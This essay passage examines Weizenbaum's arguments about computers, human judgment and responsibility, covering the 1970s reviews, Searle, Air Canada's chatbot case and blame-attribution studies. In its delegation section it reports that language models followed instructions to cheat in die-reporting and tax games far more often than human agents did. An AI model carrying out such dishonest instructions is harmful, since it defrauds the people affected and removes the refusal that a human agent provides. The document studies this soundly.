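Weizenbaum's argument could also rule out many human judges. He partly accepted this, writing that in every culture there are matters on which no outsider can make a responsible decision. Yet judges regularly sentence people whose lives have been very different from their own, and the usual remedy is for the judge to listen and learn. If partial understanding can be enough for a judge, his defenders have to explain why it never could be for a computer. They can reply that the judge at least has a body and had a childhood. By Weizenbaum's 1967 standard, though, these give her an advantage, and how much of an advantage she needs depends on the case.

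### McCarthy's "Unreasonable Book"

In his 1976 review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy listed five main points in the book, beginning with the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.

Weizenbaum denied saying this and cited the page where he had refused to put a bound on machine intelligence. McCarthy had also accused him of wanting to give up on any problem still unsolved after twenty years. Weizenbaum pointed to a sentence in which he called it wrong to argue from "our present ignorance" that computers will never do something. The text supports him on both points. McCarthy later described the book more accurately, as setting no limit on the problems computers could solve except those that require understanding humans.

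Weizenbaum agreed that the main points of his book included another of the five, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses in the process. He feared that people treated by a machine would come to think of themselves as mere objects. He wrote that many surgeons see their patients as objects to cut and sew for so many years that they end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He believed that machine therapy would also change people's idea of what a human being is, and that human culture could not bear the harm.

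This objection doesn't depend on how well the program works, so McCarthy's "if it cured people" doesn't answer it. But it is a prediction about patients, and Weizenbaum gave no evidence for it. His comparison isn't evidence, because it concerns what years of surgery do to the surgeon. Researchers could test the prediction by asking patients how they see themselves before and after using a therapy program, but the Therabot trial reported on symptoms and on the patients' bond with the program.

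McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that his children were biologically his own, and whether he had relied on science for the most important decisions of his life. The example of the children shows that people know things without doing any science. But science can test this knowledge, since a blood test could have proved McCarthy wrong. McCarthy could also have typed it into a computer, and Weizenbaum's argument about machines requires knowledge that can't be typed into one.

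Weizenbaum said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, whether science, religion, a political dogma or the computer metaphor. He said he had nothing against science until somebody treated it as the only legitimate perspective.

The exchange was bad-tempered. McCarthy traced the book to "new left" politics, and Weizenbaum compared this to calling people "pinko". Greenberger complained in his letter that *Physics Today* had let McCarthy review a book that severely criticized McCarthy's work, and likened this to "letting the wolf tend the sheep".

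They did disagree about morals, however. Weizenbaum had called some applications obscene, such as connecting computers to animal brains, and thought the idea of them should disgust any civilized person. McCarthy wanted people to wait until such applications were practical and then weigh their benefits and drawbacks. His method is right if everything that matters about a decision can be counted as a benefit or a drawback. Weizenbaum thought some things shouldn't be weighed this way, and neither man persuaded the other.

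### Two more reviews from Stanford

The most careful of the Stanford reviews came from the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) reduced the book to a short argument:

- **P1.** It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons".
- **P2.** Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
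- **P3.** It is therefore wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thought Weizenbaum had left readers to decide for themselves whether P1 and P2 were true. He objected to P1, arguing that we sometimes want to be treated as less than whole persons, as when voters want to be anonymous.

Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy, written earlier that year, concedes part of the same point. He said that a surgeon has to distance himself from the patient to cut into living flesh, and that this is acceptable as long as he keeps hold "somewhere in his inner being" of the patient as a whole person. But if that is enough, P3 no longer follows. A computer could do the part of the work that calls for detachment, as long as someone involved keeps the whole patient in view. Buchanan recommended something close to this. He wanted programs that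 could show how they had reached a result, and managers who understood the programs and were prepared to overrule them.

Buchanan also objected to what he called the book's "anti-rationalism". Weizenbaum had asked why scientists who proposed to halt some dangerous experiments on DNA felt they had to give a reason, and had urged people to say no when an inner voice told them something was wrong. Buchanan replied that knowing someone has consulted his conscience doesn't necessarily make us safer, because we don't know what it tells him. This seems right, and it matters most for the claims about what ought not to be done. If someone wants to keep computers out of the courts, for example, other people need reasons they can examine.

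Weizenbaum never gave Buchanan a full answer. In a message to him that September, Weizenbaum (1976) called the review "sufficiently deep" that he would want to think about it at length before responding, and said he wouldn't find the time.

The Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg had worked with Buchanan on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists identify molecules, so both men had a stake in AI. In his review, also titled *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg accepted the core of the argument. He was persuaded that compassion and judgment need a lifetime's experience of being human, "of having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever have this experience. He therefore expected many realms to remain "uniquely human".

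Lederberg rejected much of the rest. He read Weizenbaum as prophesying that computers would never match human creative imagination to any significant degree, and considered this mostly an assertion of faith that science could hardly test. He also disliked the suggestion that the human brain is fundamentally incomprehensible. Biologists had once thought that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, and Lederberg blamed this belief for long delays in working out the structure of DNA, which turned out to be remarkably simple.

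Lederberg also answered Weizenbaum's fear that successful AI would make people treat each other as mere machines. He wrote that the most savage tyrannies in history, including Nazism, had never doubted that human life contains a special vital force, but had believed that their own people had more than an equal share of it. He concluded that people who think life has a mechanical basis are the least likely to sacrifice anyone to an ideology. That is too optimistic as a general rule, but the history does count against Weizenbaum, because people have dehumanized each other for thousands of years without a mechanical theory of the mind.

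Weizenbaum withdrew his response to an early version of this review because Lederberg had revised the review, partly to take account of Weizenbaum's comments.

### Dreyfus and Searle

Two philosophers at Berkeley made better-known arguments that resemble Weizenbaum's. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that people recognize patterns and cope with new situations using their bodies and skills that no set of rules captures, so computers programmed with rules would fail at much of what people do easily. John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, applies even to computers that succeed. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him how to answer Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He wrote that the argument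 applied to ELIZA as well as to more advanced programs. The man in the room resembles Weizenbaum's foreigner with the good ear, except that the foreigner has very few rules and Searle's man has all he needs. Weizenbaum shared Dreyfus's interest in the body, but Dreyfus was mainly predicting what computers would fail to do, and a successful computer could prove him wrong. Such a success wouldn't refute Searle, but his argument leaves open what anyone should do about a program's lack of understanding. A hospital could accept that its program understands nothing and still use it. In 1967 Weizenbaum would have disagreed with Searle, since he was then happy to say that a program understood geometry if it asked the right questions and got the right answers.

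### What later systems have refuted

Several of the book's claims about what computers could do have turned out to be wrong. Weizenbaum expected speech recognition to be so expensive that even a large hospital couldn't afford it, but phones now include it for free. He thought the best programs of his day, those in mathematics and chemistry, succeeded because there were "strong theories" of these subjects, and Lederberg agreed. Language models now write fluent prose on almost any subject, although nobody has a strong theory of how people do it.

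The dinner invitation no longer works as an example either. If a user describes the shy young man and asks what he might mean, a current language model can explain that he may be lonely or in love and afraid to say so. Weizenbaum's literal claim was about Schank's methods, which language models don't use, and he could still say truthfully that the model has never longed for anyone. But he presented the invitation as something a computer would fail to understand. By the standard of purposes and tolerances he set in 1967, the model understands it about as well as a friend giving advice would need to.

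His argument about rules also fails. He may have been right that people can't write down much of what they know, but that doesn't mean computers can't acquire it. A language model learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules first. Lederberg foresaw this in 1976. He found it hard to see how programs that people had written out in detail could solve some of the more complex problems, and suggested letting programs grow. He also concluded that we shouldn't trust such a program just because its designers were intelligent, and should test it like any other experiment.

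Claude helped Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. If Weizenbaum did make the prophecy about creative imagination that Lederberg attributed to him, he was wrong, at least about mathematics.

Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's intelligence would be alien to some human affairs has held up better. Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about childhood, illness and grief, but they have not lived through any of them. People can test how much that matters for a given task. They can't test his broader claim, that computer intelligence is alien to all genuine human concerns, because however much a computer helped with such a concern, he could say that it had done so in an alien way. Greenberger accused AI researchers of having built a closed system that no fact could disprove, and the same complaint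 applies here.

Even if Weizenbaum was wrong about what computers can do, that would not refute his claim that they ought not to make certain decisions, because he had already assumed that a computer might decide correctly. A better computer would only do so more often. If it was wrong to let a machine sentence people when it would have chosen the right sentences only by luck, it may still be wrong when the machine is designed to choose them correctly.

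Acting on Weizenbaum's argument has greater drawbacks now than it did in 1976. No computer then could have done a judge's or a psychiatrist's work, so refusing to use one made nobody worse off. Where a program now does better than the people available, keeping it out means that some patients and defendants will get worse decisions, and anyone who takes Weizenbaum's side has to explain to them what they gain in return.

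## Weizenbaum's case that machines let people evade responsibility

Weizenbaum argued that when officials rely on a computer, they come to feel that nobody made the decision, and the people it harms have nobody to argue with. He thought one benefit of having a person decide is that someone has to answer for the decision. This argument, which began with a few sentences about ELIZA, doesn't depend on whether computers can understand human lives.

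In the discussion section of his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum suggested that "credibility" may be a better word than "plausibility" for what keeps up a user's good opinion of a machine conversational partner. He wrote that people with real power were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. Whoever was responsible for interpreting "what the machine says" had to keep judging whether to believe it, much as ELIZA's users did. ELIZA had shown how easily a program can create the illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in this.

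Weizenbaum was right to say "perhaps", because feeling understood by a program isn't the same as trusting its decisions. DOCTOR hardly ever gave advice, so its users had little chance to follow any. Garfinkel's students are better evidence, since they accepted random answers as guidance on whether to leave university. However, they thought the answers came from a human counselor. In 1966 the warning was a reasonable guess, and Weizenbaum hadn't yet suggested that anyone would use a computer as an excuse.

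### Systems without authors

Weizenbaum (1972) made that suggestion six years later in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, a *Science* article in which he contrasted two kinds of program. He approved of DENDRAL, which contained a good deal of chemical knowledge, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, because both drew on explicit theories. Unless Mathlab has a bug, a user who thinks its answer is wrong is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, which the user can look up.

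Weizenbaum described the programs that managers, government and the military relied on as "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers had strung together to make them work. Teams wrote them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them, so no person or small team understood how they worked. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, when criticism could no longer make a difference.

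Weizenbaum argued that, as a result, people were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could safely change those rules, because any substantial change would probably stop the system from working. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which no one liked but too many people depended on. His claim that such systems couldn't be safely changed has held up only partly. IBM's current mainframe operating system descends from one developed in the 1960s, but programmers have changed it a great deal.

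Rosenberg's MIT master's thesis, *Knowledge Without Wisdom* (1980), argued that there is a strong relationship between how incomprehensible a computer system is and how far people have to trust it. ELIZA gained authority differently. Anybody who reads its rules can see why it printed a reply, so a user who credits it with judgment probably hasn't read them. An official who uses one of Weizenbaum's patchworks may know that he doesn't understand it, but he has no practical way to check it.

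In the article's most quoted passage, Weizenbaum wrote that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they didn't understand while believing they still made those decisions themselves, and that "responsibility has altogether evaporated". He recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, infer the author's values and disagree. Nobody could do this with the Pentagon's systems, he argued, because they had "in a very real sense no authors".

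People did write those systems, but Weizenbaum seems to have meant that no author was still around who could explain and defend the rules. He also overstated how helpless this leaves everyone else. A district officer who knows that a village is friendly can object to its place on a target list without knowing how the program drew up the list. The officer can show that the output is wrong, but he can't find out why, and he may lose the argument if his superiors trust the program more than they trust him.

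The article isn't consistent about whether anyone remains responsible. Weizenbaum wrote that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", but a few paragraphs later he wrote that the computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences". The two statements are compatible if he meant that people remain responsible but stop accepting their responsibility. Buchanan understood the 1976 book this way and summarized it as claiming that managers, physicians and other decision makers "do not feel responsible" for what follows from a program's decisions.

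### "Someone else will"

The people who build such systems also have an excuse, which is that the systems are inevitable. Weizenbaum asked whether governments would use speech recognition mainly to spy on private conversations, and whether large organizations would use giant computer networks mainly for "antihuman purposes". To give this excuse in reply, he wrote, is "to surrender one's humanity". A person who gives it either believes that society has already lost control of its technology or takes what Weizenbaum called the "thoroughly immoral position" that someone else will do the work if he doesn't.

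It is often true that "someone else will" build a system if one scientist refuses. When several laboratories are able to build it, the refusal may only delay it. But that doesn't excuse the person who does build it, just as a thief isn't excused because another thief was about to rob the same house. Believing the prediction can also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book, which Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes on this point, that computers had become indispensable only because institutions had rebuilt themselves around them.

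Weizenbaum put much of the blame on his own profession. He thought most of the harm computers could do came from the properties people attributed to them, and that the public got these ideas from computer scientists' claims and the press. So he believed computer scientists had a duty to be modest and to make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear". As a warning, he mentioned a programming error that had destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971.

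### Instrumental reason and the war in Vietnam

By 1976 Weizenbaum called the habit of mind behind this evasion "instrumental reason", meaning reasoning about how to reach given ends without judging the ends themselves. He had already described it in the 1972 article, where a simple man who hears about large data banks asks "Do we need these things?" People under the influence of technology ask only how to make them safe, replacing "is it good?" with "will it work?".

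Many of his examples came from the Vietnam War. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Weizenbaum's book of the same name, retells one about a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing. They didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

Other sources confirm the main facts. Science for the People, a magazine by politically radical scientists, identified the group as Jason, about forty academics, including some of the best-known physicists in America, who advised the Defense Department in secret. The Pentagon Papers revealed that a Jason group had outlined the plan in 1966, proposing a barrier of sensors and mines as an alternative to bombing to stop supplies reaching the south. The Air Force later used such sensors, together with computers in Thailand, to direct more bombing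 in Laos. The plan is a good example of instrumental reason, but the scientists proposed it themselves and didn't blame a computer for it.

Weizenbaum's account of the secret bombing of Cambodia is less reliable. He wrote that the Pentagon had rigged its computers to turn genuine reports of air strikes into false ones, that officials believed the false reports because they came from a computer, and that Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained of having become a slave to these machines. Hersh (1983) describes an Air Force colonel, Ray Sitton, listing bombing options on a board for Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. In 1973 Major Hal Knight, who had supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, testified to the Senate that he had burned the records of the real targets and reported false ones. So people falsified the reports by hand before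 any computer in Washington processed them. Moorer's complaint still supports Weizenbaum's case, though not in the way Weizenbaum intended. Moorer blamed computers for a deception that his own officers had designed, and he could do so without an incomprehensible program.

The 1972 article also mentions "target selection systems used in Vietnam" but doesn't name one or cite a source. The best-documented military database of that war, the Hamlet Evaluation System, produced monthly reports and maps showing which side controlled each hamlet. Army officers spent thousands of working days on it. Commanders could use its reports when deciding where to attack, but people in the field supplied the ratings, and the system didn't order any strikes.

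Instrumental reason doesn't need a computer either. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* describes how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his staff believed that with enough data they could make war completely rational and controllable. They measured progress largely by counting enemy dead, which can be done by hand. Computers let them handle far more numbers, and perhaps made the numbers more impressive, but McNamara's staff chose what to count.

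### What Weizenbaum would not build

The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* adds battlefield planning to the legal and psychiatric decisions that Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers, especially because large AI programs cannot be understood. He also said there were two kinds of application that nobody should build. Downes quotes both and finds these criteria weaker than the first part of Weizenbaum's case for moral limits on science, which Downes considers eloquent.

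The first kind is the applications he called obscene, such as linking computers to animal brains. The second is those with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and his example was speech recognition. According to the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, he thought the Navy might use it to control ships by voice and others might use it to monitor telephone calls.

The second criterion rules out too much. Weizenbaum had opened the 1972 article with the microscope, which led to the germ theory of disease, prepared the way for Darwin and weakened the Church. He pointed out that nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen these effects, so by his criterion its inventors should not have built it. In the book he made an exception for applications that meet a pressing human need nothing else can easily meet, but this would not have covered the microscope, because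 nobody knew that people needed it to fight infection until they had used it.

Weizenbaum later gave computer scientists a simpler rule. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), who ran a working group on computers and ethics that Weizenbaum attended, quotes it as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule is hard to dispute, and it stops people from excusing a wrong act by saying a computer did it. But it doesn't cover the book's main cases, sentencing criminals and treating patients, because people ought to do both.

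### The argument step by step

Weizenbaum never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the article and the book, it goes roughly like this:

1. Large programs outgrow anybody's understanding.
2. People treat the output as authoritative anyway, partly because computer scientists and journalists have exaggerated what computers can do.
3. Nobody who can't follow the program can give its reasons or argue against them.
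4. Officials act on the output and regard the computer as having decided, so they don't accept blame for the result, and other people blame them less.
5. When somebody asks why the system exists at all, its builders answer that it was inevitable.
6. People therefore do serious harm that nobody answers for.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. The first three steps could all be true of an official who still takes the blame. A minister, for example, may resign over a mistake deep inside a department she could never have supervised in detail.

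Step 4 can also happen without the first three. In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre left all but 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of the first round of vaccinations, although they were treating Covid patients. Some administrators and people working from home were on the list. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reports that the leadership apologized and blamed "very complex algorithms". The algorithm was a scoring formula that gave points for things like age and job, and anyone on the staff could have worked through it. The leadership could still use its supposed complexity as an excuse, but the excuse didn't work, since at least 100 residents protested.

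### Do people blame the machine?

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, wanted to know whether people who blame a computer mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science students for an hour and a half each about two stories of computer error. In one, a cancer patient received too much radiation, and in the other, the computer rejected a qualified job applicant. In some versions the computer acted alone, in others a junior worker such as a hospital orderly operated it, and in others an expert such as the patient's doctor oversaw it.

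Most of the students (83%) thought computers could make decisions or have intentions. About a fifth of the students, roughly six, consistently blamed the computer for the error. The version of the story made no significant difference, but with so few students the researchers could easily have missed one.

Nearly all the students' reasons for blaming the computer (96%) were that it had been part of the chain of events leading to the harm. Most of their reasons for blaming people (80%) were that those people had failed to meet a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. So the students mostly blamed the computer the way a driver blames ice for a crash, which he can do and still admit that he was going too fast. Step 4 requires that students who blamed the computer blamed the designers or operators less, and the short published report doesn't show whether they did.

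Joo tested that directly. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among those involved. On average they gave the AI 8%, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. People who attributed more of a mind to the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

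That was only a correlation, so Joo ran two experiments in which some people read about a humanlike AI. In one it was Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked coffee and had a dog, and in the other it was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. The control groups read about an ordinary, nameless AI. Participants in the first experiment (163 people) rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7, while those in the second (101 people) again divided 100% of the blame.

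| | Separate ratings, plain AI | Separate ratings, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Team managing the AI | not asked | not asked | 31% | 30% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |

In both experiments, people blamed the AI more when it seemed to have a mind. They blamed the company less only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so that any extra blame for the AI had to come from someone else's share. When people could blame everyone as much as they liked, they blamed the company slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for the drop in the company's share is also weak. Joo used a one-sided test, which gave a 4.5% probability of a drop at least this large arising by chance.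 The more usual two-sided test would give about 9%, above the conventional limit of 5%.

Joo takes these results as early signs of scapegoating but warns that they depend on how one measures blame. They seem weaker than that to me.

Even guitar-playing Tony got only a tenth of the blame, less than half the company's share. The participants were also judging strangers in a story, whereas Weizenbaum was at least as worried about what officials let themselves believe about their own decisions.

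### Do people behave worse through a machine?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, came closer to that worry. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a program report for them:

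| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each roll | 95% |
| A program with rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always six | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

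The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. The results were similar in a first study of 597 people and in a second that let 801 people choose whether to delegate. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to tell the program to lie, and perhaps doesn't have to admit to himself that he is lying.

The 15% figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who moved it one notch counted as a partial cheat. But the researchers also found the same pattern in the size of the reported numbers.

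This supports part of step 4, since people did accept dishonest results more readily when a machine produced them, but it doesn't show that they did so because they saw the machine as an agent. A manager can also tell a subordinate to "get the numbers up" and leave the rest unsaid, and no one in these studies could use the dial on a human assistant. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for both humans and language models, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked this of machines more often. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the difference was small, with people wanting human agents to declare 85% of their income and machines to declare 83%.

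The larger difference was that the language models obeyed more often than people did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban to the user's instructions reduced this, and newer models may behave differently. Weizenbaum worried that the bomber pilot never sees the village, but a pilot can refuse to fly. Replacing a person with a program that is less likely to refuse weakens that safeguard, regardless of who is blamed afterwards.

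Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegating made people more prosocial in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people who hired human agents to share out money tended to choose those who gave away the least.

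### The airline and its chatbot

Moffatt v. Air Canada is the best-known case of a company trying to deny responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

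An employee later admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay, so Moffatt took it to a tribunal that handles small claims in British Columbia.

According to tribunal member Christopher Rivers in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and accounts of the case often present his summary as the airline's own argument. The airline's excuse also covered its human staff, so it could have tried it before it had a chatbot.

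Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) calls the decision a milestone but also an incremental step, since earlier law had dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

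The case also shows that a machine can make it easier to hold someone responsible. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Moffatt had also spoken to a human representative of the airline by telephone that day, but there was no evidence of whether they had discussed applying after the trip. If the representative had given the same wrong advice, Moffatt might well have lost. Köbis and colleagues similarly note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

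A record of what a program printed isn't an explanation of why, however, and Weizenbaum wanted reasons that people could argue with. Rivers's decision has them. He set out his arithmetic, so a reader can find two slips of ten dollars, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The two fares add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto comes to $464.23, not $474.23. (A computer would have added them correctly.)

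Weizenbaum's argument concerned harder cases than Moffatt's. Moffatt was dealing with a single company, Air Canada, whose website had one false sentence and gave the true policy on another page, and was willing to pursue the matter for over a year. A person wrongly denied a loan by a program may never learn of the mistake.

### Excuses older than the computer

Long before computers, people evaded blame by saying that they had followed orders, that the committee had decided, or that the rules left them no choice. Reinhart, in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, describes how hard it is to say who should answer for a harm when many people contributed to it and no single contribution directly caused it. Weizenbaum's pilot avoids thinking about his victims because he flies so high above them, and Air Canada's defence would also have applied to a telephone clerk.

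So Weizenbaum has to show that computers make evasion easier or more common, not just that people use them for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a more careful account of this in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers to accountability and revisit them for machine learning:

- **Many hands.** So many people and companies help to make a system that each can point to the others.
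- **Bugs.** Developers shrug off errors by saying that all software has them.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights of owning software without accepting responsibility for the harm it does.

Only the third barrier involves treating the machine as an agent. The other three would remain even if everybody stopped doing that, so Weizenbaum's focus on the blurred difference between humans and machines covers only part of the problem. The problem of many hands is the oldest of the four, but software probably makes it worse, because a program can include code from people who never knew what it would be used for.

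Insisting that a computer is only a tool can also help its designers escape blame, because the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever was using it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives the example of the Patriot missile system in 2003. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with too little training and confusing, often incorrect displays. Although the operators formally made the final decision, the people who designed and deployed the system had already made most of it, and blaming the operators would have hidden that. Weizenbaum had partly allowed for this in 1972, when he told computer scientists that they were responsible for making their systems' limits clear.

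### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think machines not only give people excuses but can also leave nobody responsible. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, but neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after it has learned from new data. Blaming them would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame either.

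Weizenbaum and Matthias both start from machines that nobody fully understands, but Weizenbaum thought that people were responsible and were pretending otherwise. If Matthias is right, an official who says "the computer decided" may be telling the truth.

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes an applicant whom a computer has turned down. Even specialists may be unable to explain the result, blaming the computer is pointless, and it may be unclear whom to petition. When a human decides, the applicant can challenge the reasoning and hold that person responsible for bias or carelessness.

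The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* divides the responses to such problems into those that reconsider what a moral agent is and those that rethink responsibility itself. The first approach might let us call a machine responsible, but that would do little for its victims unless the machine could pay compensation or change its behavior. The second is more promising, because the law already holds people liable for some harms they couldn't predict in detail. For example, a tiger's owner can be liable for a bite without having known whom the tiger would bite, because he knew the animal was dangerous.

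The same reasoning closes much of the gap for machines. A hospital that lets a program choose drug doses may be unable to foresee a particular overdose, but it can foresee that the program will sometimes be wrong, and it can decide how much to test it, who will check the doses and what to do for patients it harms. It is responsible for those choices even if nobody could have predicted the error. There may still be a few cases in which everyone took proper care and the machine did something terrible anyway. Somebody can still compensate the victims, but there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, as in some accidents that involve no computer.
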